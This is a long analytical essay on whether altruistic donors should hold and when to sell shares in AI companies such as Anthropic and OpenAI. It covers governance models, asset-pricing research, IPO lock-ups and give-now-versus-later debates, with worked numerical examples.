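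A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* raised a different objection. The commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. They found it hard to stomach a plan that would legitimise giving founders and early investors extra ownership of the universe, because those people had, in the commenter's view, made the world more dangerous.

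Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still add a higher tax bracket, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, though rates close to 100% would be incompatible with his model. He accepted that company insiders might misuse their positions, but said government officials and heads of charities do so too. Under his plan, a project would need approval from both the company and its host government, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's.

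For a shareholder without a board seat, the speed of AI progress may be the bigger problem. Bostrom expects that the faster AI advances, the more will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions, but shareholders typically elect directors only once a year. He also intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so shareholders' votes might help shape the conditions for a permanent settlement but not count in the settlement itself.

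MacAskill prefers an international AGI project modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a satellite network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a monopoly on AGI development that makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship and avoids locking in major decisions where possible. Intelsat's shareholders were its member countries, so private investors would have influence over a close copy only through a government. But a project that left major decisions open would give altruists more time in which their money could matter.

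### Lock-in that leaves room for trade

Even if shares survive lock-in, their owners may be able to change very little with them. For example, an AI-enforced constitution might guarantee every existing property right but forbid selling star systems or granting legal rights to digital minds (AI systems or uploaded people that may be able to suffer). A fund holding such shares could then collect income for a million years without being able to spend it on its intended purpose.

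A constitution that let owners bargain would be much better for the fund. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how a small minority could get most of what it wanted through trade. They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money than their coins.

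The same could be true of digital minds. If treating them well everywhere cost their owners 0.01% of the world's resources, and the owners didn't care either way, the fund could pay for all of it with half of its 0.02%. But if the fund wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings, it could fill only its own 0.02%, unless it had something else the other owners wanted.

Trade works best between people who want different things. People who care most about the Milky Way could keep it and leave distant galaxies to those who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If the welfarists choose the methods that interfere least with what the ecologists value, each side gets 60 points for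 certain, instead of an average of 50 if they fight for control.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between groups that each want to fill as much space as possible with their own very specific ideal. They also expect great wealth to make such wants more common. Once people have everything else they want, they may spend their remaining wealth on something that never satisfies them, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. Their rough guess implies that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, about one in 100 people with unlimited wants would be. The fund would then compete mostly with people who wanted the galaxies for other reasons.

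The exact division of resources would hardly matter to anyone who only wants a comfortable life. Bostrom notes that a person with ten solar systems could satisfy most personal needs as well as one with 1,000 galaxies. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander describes futures in which oligarchs capture everything as a small fraction of the possibilities. He jokes that even the worst of these would leave people with a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. An altruist with unlimited aims has more reason to care about the other 90%.

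Threats could make trade dangerous. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless the fund handed over its galaxies, and the fund would lose whether it gave in or refused. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources this way. A commenter on *AI 2040* points out that the scenario has rules against slavery and torture, which would prevent some threats of this kind. But a majority with the power to ban torture could also ban things that only a minority values.

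A shareholder whose claim nobody recognises would have no part in settling these values and institutions. What each side gets from a bargain depends on what it would have without one, and someone who would otherwise have nothing has very little to offer.

### Why money may matter only before the settlement

While a question is still open, a donor can pay for research, lobbying or campaigns that might change the answer. Once AI systems that nobody can reprogram enforce one answer, no official can change it, so a donor could no longer pay to influence it, though they could still buy things that the rules allow.

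People may also be cheaper to bargain with before they become rich. Many voters today would give up a distant galaxy for a secure income or a longer life. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who already have both will want more of the things they can never get enough of, which makes their agreement much harder to buy. Today, $10 million could change how a small town uses its land, but it wouldn't sway people who each owned a galaxy.

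Early lock-in would also remove much of the advantage of patient investing. After 20 years, a foundation that spends 5% of its endowment a year has far less than one that earns the same returns and reinvests everything, but after five years it still has 77% as much. If lock-in came then, the patient foundation would have gained little by waiting, while the other would have had five years to influence the result.

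Waiting could pay off if the settlement were an auction, because the richest bidder would get the most. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* warns that people who expect an auction will grab as much wealth as they can before AGI arrives, take reckless bets and fight safety measures that might delay their gains. An altruist who bought AI shares to bid for galaxies would have the same incentive. Handing out space in stages would weaken it. A supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A* raises the option of distributing 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Money could then matter for far longer, if people could use it to bid in the later rounds.

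## Can the gains be spent before the outcome is decided?

Donors who want to influence a permanent settlement need their money before it happens, and those who own shares may be able to get it in time. A share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so it can rise years before the profits arrive. Someone who sells then receives cash under today's laws, and the buyer takes on the risk that the share won't be honoured after the transition.

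Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if its company builds AI that transforms the economy, and $20 if it doesn't. If investors put the chance of success at 10%, the share costs $118, ignoring interest and any allowance for risk. If new evidence raises that chance to 50%, the price rises to $510. A donor who bought at $118 can then sell for more than four times as much, even though the company hasn't earned any more yet.

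Selling early works only if investors notice soon enough, the donor is free to sell, and enough time remains for the spending to have an effect. If buyers think a successful company has a 40% chance of losing everything to a government or an AI takeover, they will pay only $310 at the same 50% chance of success. A donor who sells early escapes the seizure but still bears part of the risk, because the shares sell for less.

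### What bond prices suggest

Shares in AI companies can rise for ordinary commercial reasons, so economists have looked at bonds for signs that investors expect something bigger. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more interest to attract savers. A simple version is

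r ≈ ρ + γg + d

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, γ measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer, and d is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings useless. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 points.

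Chow and colleagues first made this argument when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. An altruist who believes the second explanation might consider AI shares a bargain, but will make no money from being right until other investors change their minds. If they do so only in the last few months before transformative AI arrives, the money may come too late to spend well.

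In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether bond investors reacted to AI news on 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading labs released major models. On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around these dates and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, the drop means investors came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of "doom" or "bliss", or both. Bliss here is abundance so complete that savings no longer matter. Bond prices can't distinguish bliss from doom, because savings are useless in both.

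A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields fell mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast, although under the simple formula they should have risen. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* both call the fall in yields a puzzle.

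The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had already objected that "economic growth" can take different forms. Growth might come mostly as new medicines, and people might then save more now to buy them later. The gains might also go mostly to other people. Workers who fear losing their jobs while AI's owners get rich have a strong reason to save, and their saving would push interest rates down.

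The evidence therefore suggests that investors pay attention to AI progress, but it doesn't show that they expect a transition soon. The direct effect on share prices is small. In the earlier example of a $50 share, lowering the required return of 6% by 0.12 percentage points would raise the price by about $1.50.

### A hedge that other people also want

The same fear could have a much larger effect on AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who buy these shares as insurance against losing out to AI. Andrew Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents used his outline to write almost everything after the preface, and he corrected a handful of errors by hand.

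A singularity in this model is a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the baseline, it raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The rest goes to people with private stakes in AI, such as founders, and to the owners of companies that don't exist yet. Total dividends also rise by 50%, and listed AI companies' share of them rises from 15% to 32%, so AI dividends grow by a factor of 3.2. Other companies' dividends grow by a factor of only 1.2.

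The household pays extra for AI shares because they pay most when it is poorest. Chen assumes that an extra dollar becomes worth more as consumption falls, by a factor of (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.16, when a singularity cuts consumption to 75% of its previous level. The household will therefore accept a lower average return on shares that pay out then. The price-dividend ratios below show how many years of current dividends each kind of share costs.

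| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A higher risk of extinction shrinks the premium on AI shares, because the shares are useful as insurance only if the household survives to spend the money. When the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of annual dividends as other shares if there is no risk of extinction, and 1.7 times as much if the risk is 20%.

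The table also shows how shareholders could profit before a transition. If investors raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.1% to 1%, AI shares become about two and a half times as expensive, even with no singularity and no change in dividends. Altruists who already own the shares can then sell them to worried households at the higher price.

Altruists who buy after that pay for insurance through lower average returns. Chen points out that, in earlier research on innovation, growth stocks earn less on average because they protect investors in this way. With a 1% yearly chance and no extinction, the formulas behind the table imply an expected return of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on others. Over ten years, $1 million would grow on average to about $2.0 million in AI shares or $2.6 million in other shares.

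Whether that is a good deal depends on how much more good the altruist's money would do after a singularity. The household breaks even because an extra dollar would be worth 3.16 times as much to it after a singularity. If a dollar for the altruist's cause would do only twice as much good, the altruist would be overpaying for AI shares and should prefer others. But an altruist who expects a singularity sooner than the market does might still find AI shares cheap. If the market puts the chance of a singularity at 1% a year and the altruist puts it above about 3%, AI shares are the better purchase even if money is no more useful afterwards.

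Competition among buyers can also be wasteful. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people who save because they expect control of AI labour to go to the wealthy. In the model, everyone saves far more and interest rates rise, but nobody ends up with a larger share of that labour. Altruists who tried to buy influence this way would gain only if they saved more aggressively than others.

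Chen's premium depends on households being unable to buy most of the equity that would protect them, and it would largely disappear if they could buy all of it. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that the company's listing lets ordinary investors buy its shares directly and should eventually bring the shares into index funds and retirement plans. More listings could therefore make existing AI shares less valuable as insurance, though households still couldn't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. People would also pay less for this insurance if they expected the government to share the gains from AI.

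The model could also help explain why bond yields fall. Chen doesn't price bonds, but under his assumptions a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the yearly chance of a singularity would lower yields on safe bonds by about 0.12 points, close to the fall that Andrews and Farboodi found. The match is only suggestive, since Chen chose his numbers for illustration.

The paper contains a known error. Its third proposition is that households might block AI development that would benefit society overall, because they can't insure themselves against losing out. Chen writes in the preface that this is incorrect as written, because he should have told the agents to leave out extinction risk, and that the agents checking the paper missed the mistake. The proposition holds if that risk is left out, and the share prices in the table don't depend on the proposition.

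### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, showed that a share price can rise well before the profits arrive. The company sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering so far. The first trade was at $111.50, and the price briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell the next day to $88.30, 21% below the first trade.

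Most existing holders could not have sold at those prices. Companies usually ask insiders to sign lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for a time after a listing, to avoid flooding the market. Staff could sell 10% of their Anthropic shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the next releases from the lock-up.

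| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell |
| --- | --- |
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff and directors, but not founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The remaining releases continue over the following year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not issued yet. The public offering was only 1.127 billion shares, so much of the company could come onto the market within a year. MarketWatch expects this to put downward pressure on the share price if holders sell.

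An altruist waiting for a lock-up to end therefore faces two risks. The price may fall before the shares can be sold, and other holders may all want to sell on the same day. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

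Before the listing, Anthropic's staff had far fewer ways to raise money for charity. Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, suggested a workaround in its 2025 *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*. An employee would exchange a financial interest in some shares for cash from an outside donor who wanted to invest in Anthropic. The employee could give the cash away at once, while the donor would wait for a chance to sell the shares. That April, Manifund noted that Anthropic wasn't very interested and was making a different arrangement.

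### How much altruistic money is waiting

The largest altruistic holders would struggle to sell quickly even without lock-ups. The pledges by Anthropic's co-founders cover about 1.34 billion shares, more than the company and its underwriters sold in the record offering. The founders could give the shares directly to charities, which in the United States usually avoids capital gains tax, but the charities would probably still have to sell over many months or accept a lower price.

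The OpenAI Foundation has an even larger stake, which Porcaro puts at 26% of the company. That stake was worth roughly $220 billion in June 2026, according to AICV (2026), a business briefing service. The Foundation could presumably sell a good deal of its stock without losing control, because its power to appoint OpenAI's board doesn't come from the size of its stake.

AICV also reports a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, that money from these new AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving, raising total American giving by 6–17%. Much of the money may go to universities, hospitals and other causes unrelated to AI. The estimate also depends on share prices. If AI shares halved, the donors would have about half as much to give, and if they rose tenfold, most of these donors would get richer at the same time.

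Employees who plan to donate have a further reason to sell some of their shares. Their salaries depend on the same company, and so do many other donors to the causes they support. If the company failed, an employee might lose both their job and the money they planned to donate, just as a charity they support lost several other donors. Employees who sell don't have to give immediately. They could buy shares in other AI companies or in an index fund and decide later when to give.

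Where the proceeds go affects how they can be used. Many wealthy Americans use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. Money in such a fund can generally go only to charities, which may do only limited lobbying and can't support political candidates. A donor who later decides that elections matter most for AI safety can't withdraw the money to spend on them.

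### Give now or wait for the intelligence explosion?

In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the strongest case for waiting. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in transformative AI. MacAskill and Davidson would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They don't think donors have to spend everything before AGI.

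MacAskill and Davidson's main argument is that AI could let charities spend new money faster than they could by hiring people. A charity that suddenly has ten times as much money can't find ten times as many good researchers within a year. If AI systems could do the research, the charity could pay for thousands of them almost immediately and direct them to work on biodefence, computer security or the inner workings of AI models. They expect prices to shift in unfamiliar ways as this kind of work becomes abundant, and they think donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while.

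They also note that new money might crowd out the patient donor, or attract people who are mainly good at getting grants. The donor's values might change over the years, though an independent foundation with a binding constitution could limit that. MacAskill worries most that good philanthropy might depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can give away everything they have without running out of good projects.

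In a draft of the argument, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, suggests 30–50%. For a $10 billion budget, that would be $3–5 billion instead of $500 million.

Manifund's first objection is that the donors who take AI most seriously already own AI shares. Suppose a donor could supply half the field's funding this year by giving $1 billion. If they waited for that money to grow tenfold, everyone else's AI shares would also have grown tenfold. Manifund expects $100 billion a year of new giving to become available. That would by then be $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1% of it.

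This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since most of that trillion would go to other causes. But even if only a tenth went to the donor's field, the donor would still go from providing half of the field's funding to providing about a tenth. That would hurt a donor competing with others to influence an election, but $10 billion could still buy much more vaccine research than $1 billion, unless researchers charged ten times as much.

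Manifund also thinks humans may have lost much of their influence by the time AI systems can replace human staff. It argues that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment at that point would amount to letting AI take over. MacAskill could answer that people would still choose the projects and check the results. But then the number of people able to check the work would limit how fast a donor could spend, and those people would need training beforehand.

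The two sides agree that some early spending makes later spending more effective. MacAskill thinks this kind of spending often looks best. Manifund replies that it is much the same as ordinary giving, because almost any grant can help an organisation find out what works, earn trust and prepare to grow. For instance, a policy group that wants to advise Congress during a crisis needs to know the staff of the relevant committees beforehand. Donors can learn which causes deserve support while they wait, but they are likely to learn faster by making grants and studying the results.

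MacAskill and Manifund disagree about how much can usefully be spent now. MacAskill sees good opportunities to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund answers that Americans will spend about $20 billion on the 2026 election alone, and that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. The election figure shows that a lot of money can be spent on politics, but not that another billion would produce wiser leaders.

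Manifund's figures look safer for a donor who is unsure whether the shares will stay valuable and usable. Suppose both donors start with $10 billion, spend the early part at once and see the rest grow tenfold. MacAskill's donor then has $95 billion and Manifund's has $50–70 billion. Manifund's donor has between a quarter and a half less to spend later, but spends six to ten times as much early on. If the shares become worthless or nobody can sell them, the early spending is all either donor achieves. MacAskill's plan does better if the later money is nearly certain to arrive and humans can still direct how it is used.

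Someone who wants to spend early without selling could also borrow. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate* raises the possibility of taking out a loan to give more now and less later. This should appeal to anyone who agrees with Chow and colleagues that low interest rates may be a mistake, because they could borrow cheaply from lenders who don't expect a transition. But a lender who accepts shares as security can usually force a sale if the price falls too far. A loan against AI shares could therefore leave the donor with nothing after a bad month, even if the shares later rose fiftyfold. Lock-up agreements often forbid such loans.

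### A transition of months or of years

Suppose a donor needs three months to sell shares and three more to choose grants, and the recipients need a year to hire people and do useful work, for a total of 18 months. If a transition lasts eight years, the donor can hold the shares for the first six and a half and still leave enough time. If it lasts nine months, the donor has to start selling nine months before it begins, when investors may not have noticed anything unusual and the price may still be low.

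A fast transition would also make every restriction on selling more important. If the transition began when a company listed and took nine months, an employee whose last shares unlocked after a year couldn't sell them until it was over. A government might suspend trading for part of that time, or a lab might keep its best systems secret until shortly before they had major effects, so that outside investors reacted late. In an eight-year transition, a lock-up or a trading suspension would usually only delay a sale.

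Donors could shorten the 18 months by agreeing on grants in advance, choosing organisations that already have staff and plans, and keeping some cash ready. If AI systems could do the work, the year of hiring might shrink to days, as MacAskill and Davidson hope. Donors would then compete with companies and governments for the same computers, and the price of computing might rise steeply. AI shares could help donors pay that price, because shares in companies that own chips and data centres would probably rise with it.

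A donor who expects a slow transition can sell in stages. Suppose the donor starts with $10 million in shares and sells a quarter of what is left each time the price doubles. After three doublings, they have raised almost $24 million in cash and still hold shares worth about $34 million. If they had sold nothing, they would have shares worth $80 million and no cash. This rule works well if the price climbs over several years. But if the price rises eightfold in one week near the end of a nine-month transition, all of the cash arrives so late that it can pay for only a few projects that are ready to start immediately.

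## Do shares pay off when altruistic money is least needed?

A donor who sells shares in stages as the price rises eightfold still has to consider how much good the cash can do in a world where AI shares have risen that much. The shares' average return overstates their worth to the donor if they rise mostly in futures where a donation achieves less than usual, and understates it if they rise mostly in futures where a donation achieves more.

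Let X be what a dollar of shares is worth when the donor sells, and let M be the marginal value of money at that moment, on a scale where a dollar spent today does 1 unit of good. The donor cares about the average of X times M:

E[XM] = E[X]E[M] + Cov(X, M)

E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The covariance, Cov(X, M), is positive if X and M tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are uncorrelated.

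Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a dollar of shares becomes $2.00 if progress is fast and $0.60 if it is slow, an average of $1.30. The table compares the shares with an asset that has the same average return but is uncorrelated with AI progress.

| When money does more good | M if fast | M if slow | E[XM], shares | E[XM], uncorrelated asset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
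| When AI moves fast | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.495 |
| When AI moves slowly | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.495 |

M averages 1.15 in both rows, so E[X]E[M] is 1.3 × 1.15 = 1.495. The covariance adds 0.245 in the first row and subtracts 0.245 in the second. An uncorrelated asset would need an average return of 51% to do as much good as the shares in the first row, but only about 9% in the second. So even in the second row, the shares do more good than an uncorrelated asset that earns 5%. A negative covariance lowers the value of AI equity to an altruist, but a high enough return can make up for it.

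This example exaggerates the effect because, with only two possible futures, X and M are always perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. *When to diversify?*, a post that applies the formula to charitable investing, assumes a correlation of only 30% between AI stocks and the value of money to a donor who works on AI risk. The example would have that correlation if M had a 65% chance of being high when AI moved fast and a 35% chance when it moved slowly. The shares would then score 1.57, 5% better than the uncorrelated asset. The post treats the covariance as an extra yearly return and estimates that it could exceed 1% for some investments. Ordinary expected returns run from about 0% to 15%, so an extra return of that size is useful but wouldn't make a bad investment good.

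### Tallinn's case for investing in AI

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, and TIME has named him one of the world's leading philanthropists, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. His rough policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. People often ask him why he invests in something that worries him.

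In an online discussion of Anthropic's early backers, he called this a fair criticism but gave three counterpoints: prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money from others, the amount he gives depends on his wealth, and "my philanthropy is more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster". If he is right, his wealth and the need for his donations rise together, as in the first row of the table.

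Need is likely to be greater in a faster transition, because governments and other donors would have had less time to respond and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher. But M measures what a dollar achieves, which can be little even when need is great if there is nothing useful to buy.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds that stakes in today's leading AI companies are most valuable in the 2027 case, because a longer wait gives more time for a slump or for newcomers to overtake those companies. But donors who want to prevent an AI takeover probably have more leverage in the 2035 case. In the 2027 case, the field would be short of skilled people rather than money, and donors would struggle to find projects that could use tens of billions of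 dollars well.

The note also multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future that the reduction would save. Two researchers separately scored that future, with 1 standing for the certainty of a nearly ideal one:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia's score | Will's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

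On these figures, a grant would have to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to do equal good. The 2027 scores are low mainly because a few people might seize power, and the 2045 scores are low mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence. The researchers say they could easily have ranked the 2027 case highest on another day, so the scores are weak evidence against Tallinn. The shortage of time to spend money is a stronger objection, and it doesn't depend on the scores.

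In the first row of the opening table, M is 1.5 when AI moves fast, which assumes that the donor can spend everything in time. If the donor could use only 53% of the money before the transition and the rest did no good, the average dollar would achieve 0.8, the same as when AI moves slowly. The covariance would then be zero, and if the donor could use less than 53% in time, it would be negative.

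Tallinn conceded that illiquidity greatly limits his giving and that investing in start-ups to redistribute the gains doesn't work well if powerful AI is very close. His argument is strongest if AI advances too fast for governments to prepare but slowly enough that donors have a few years to hire people and fund projects.

### Success that makes donors rich and donations less useful

On the other hand, shares may pay off when altruistic money is least needed. After a transition, they are most likely to pay in full if courts still work, humans still have some control and nobody has confiscated the company. A donor who receives a fortune in that world can infer that many of the disasters they were saving to prevent did not happen.

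In *Thoughts on the eve of AGI*, Femi (2025) summarises two reasons Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has given why money might matter little after AGI. AGI might run a command economy in which people can't buy what they want, or growth and a universal basic income might make everyone so rich that more money hardly helps. In either case, he sees little point in hoarding wealth for afterwards.

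In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who had pledged to give to charity, reached a similar conclusion. If superintelligence arrives soon and goes horribly, ScienceMon wrote, the donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. ScienceMon therefore felt pushed to give aggressively to global health now.

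A particular company's success could also reduce the need for donations. In an online discussion about selling early, one participant considered a donor who holds Anthropic shares and thinks it is the most responsible AI company. If Anthropic won, the donor's money would matter less, because the company would already be trying to do the right thing. If a less careful company won, the donor would want much more money, but their shares would have fallen.

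Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to win. A dollar invested in the winner becomes $3.00, and a dollar invested in the loser becomes $0.20. M is 0.7 if the careful company wins and 1.4 if the careless one does.

| Holding | Average return | E[XM] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful company only | $1.60 | 1.19 |
| Half in each | $1.60 | 1.68 |
| Careless company only | $1.60 | 2.17 |

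A strict hedger would buy only the company they trusted least. Many altruists would refuse, partly because they don't want to help that company. But buying shares from another investor on a stock exchange probably helps a large company very little. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that each extra dollar invested in an average listed American company increases the company's size by about three cents, and by less for the largest companies.

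A donor might also achieve more if the careful company wins. Forethought points out that many people in AI safety work at or with the leading companies, which makes those companies more likely to adopt new safety methods. A research grant could do a lot of good if the winning company used the results, but none otherwise. Nobody has measured whether this effect is large enough to outweigh the opposite one, but if it is, a holder of Anthropic shares has mission leverage and the table's values of M are the wrong way round.

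### When every donor owns the same shares

M can also fall because other donors have got rich at the same time. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman gave the example of a $100,000 gift that would have increased funding for the work he had in mind by 9% that year but only 1% the next. He concluded that he should probably give more before the new money arrived, though he acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or its staff might prefer other causes.

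When those staff had a chance to sell some of their shares in April 2026, so many held on that buyers couldn't get all the shares they wanted, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*. Holding on paid off, but it left much of the money that might support the same charities dependent on one company.

*When to diversify?* considers a case in which a group of donors holds 30% of its combined wealth in a single risky asset. Suppose the asset is equally likely to double or become worthless, and that M is inversely proportional to the group's total wealth. If the asset doubles, the group's wealth rises from 100 to 130 and M falls to 0.77. If it becomes worthless, the group's wealth falls to 70 and M rises to 1.43.

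A dollar in this asset becomes $2 when each dollar does 0.77 units of good and nothing when each dollar would do 1.43, so it does 0.77 units of good on average. A dollar in cash does 1.10 units on average. Both have the same average return, but cash does over 40% more good because it is still there when the other donors have lost their money. The post draws the same lesson from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth had been expected to fund many charities.

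If AI shares rise, a donor's political opponents may get richer too. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* notes that big technology companies and others who oppose AI regulation also own a lot of AI equity. A donor whose shares rise tenfold might therefore face opponents with ten times as much to spend on lobbying. That would cancel most of the gain for a donor trying to win a vote in Congress, but it matters much less to one who pays for vaccines.

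Donors who give to whatever cause looks best at the time are less likely than single-cause donors to find an investment that rises when their money does more good. If one cause stops needing money, they move to another, so their M varies less with AI progress. According to *When to diversify?*, the drawback of owning the same assets as other donors will probably matter more for them than any benefit from hedging.

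### The same share before and after the transition

Tallinn's argument and the argument that good outcomes make money unnecessary mostly apply to different periods. Fast progress can make money more useful in the months or years before the transition, while people can still affect how it goes. If the transition goes well, money may do much less good afterwards.

Suppose AI is advancing quickly. Just before the transition, each dollar invested in AI shares has grown to $2, and M, the good done per dollar spent, is 1.5, so selling and spending the money does 3 units of good. If the donor waits, there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover that leaves nothing and a 50% chance of a peaceful outcome in which the shares are worth $6 but M has fallen to 0.3. Waiting therefore does 0.9 units of good on average. The shares would have to be worth $20 in the peaceful outcome for waiting to do as much good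 as selling.

A participant in *We need a standard set of community advice*, a 2021 discussion of how to prepare financially for AGI, argued that an altruist should make money in the run-up and spend it just before AI takes off. Afterwards, the participant said, either everyone would be dead, or money would no longer matter, or people could still buy things but donors would have much less risk left to reduce. Another participant pointed out that this plan could work even for someone certain that AGI would make money obsolete, as long as other investors didn't expect that.

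Holding shares to donate later fails if the shares rise too late for donors to use the money. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that very high returns will tend to come when powerful AI is close, so the donors who gain most will also have the least time to spend their gains. If AI takes longer, donors will have more time, but their shares may have risen less.

The period between today and a settled future may also last a while. Jackson Wagner, replying to ScienceMon, expects a transition in which AI at roughly human level changes society quickly but ordinary people can still influence how it turns out, unless AI systems seize control within hours or weeks. He thinks that by then it will be clearer which problems matter most, but more people will be working on them. A donor's shares would probably be worth more in that period than today, and M could still be high.

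### No need, or no way to help

Money does little good if nobody needs it or if it can't buy what people need. The four outcomes differ in which of these problems is more likely.

| Outcome | Need after the transition | Ways for a donor to help | Likely payoff from shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned takeover | Enormous, if anyone survives | Few or none | Usually little or nothing |
| State capture | High, especially for political freedom | Only what the rulers allow | Anything from nothing to a fortune |
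| Benign multipolar growth | Low for many human needs, high for neglected causes | Many | Often high |
| Value lock-in | Depends on which values become permanent | Only what the settled rules allow | Depends on the settlement |

Before a misaligned takeover, altruists need money badly but shares don't pay. Afterwards, M is close to zero because humans can no longer change much, so altruists lose little if their shares still don't pay. Such a takeover is sometimes counted as a future in which shares fail when money is badly needed, but that is true only of the period before it.

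This can reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose takeover and benign growth are equally likely. After a takeover, both the payoff X and M are zero. After benign growth, a dollar of shares is worth $10 and M is 0.2, meaning a dollar does a fifth as much good as it does today. E[XM] is then 1.0, whereas E[X]E[M] is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The covariance is therefore positive, even though the shares pay only after benign growth, when money does less good than it does today.

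The positive covariance gives little reason to hold the shares, though. It is an advantage only over an asset that would pay $5 even after a takeover, and no such asset exists. The donor's alternative is to spend the dollar today, which also does 1.0 unit of good, so a tenfold return in the good outcome is only just enough to justify waiting. Tallinn told TIME that it is healthier to focus on "the world where you can still make a difference", and spending before a takeover is a way to act on that.

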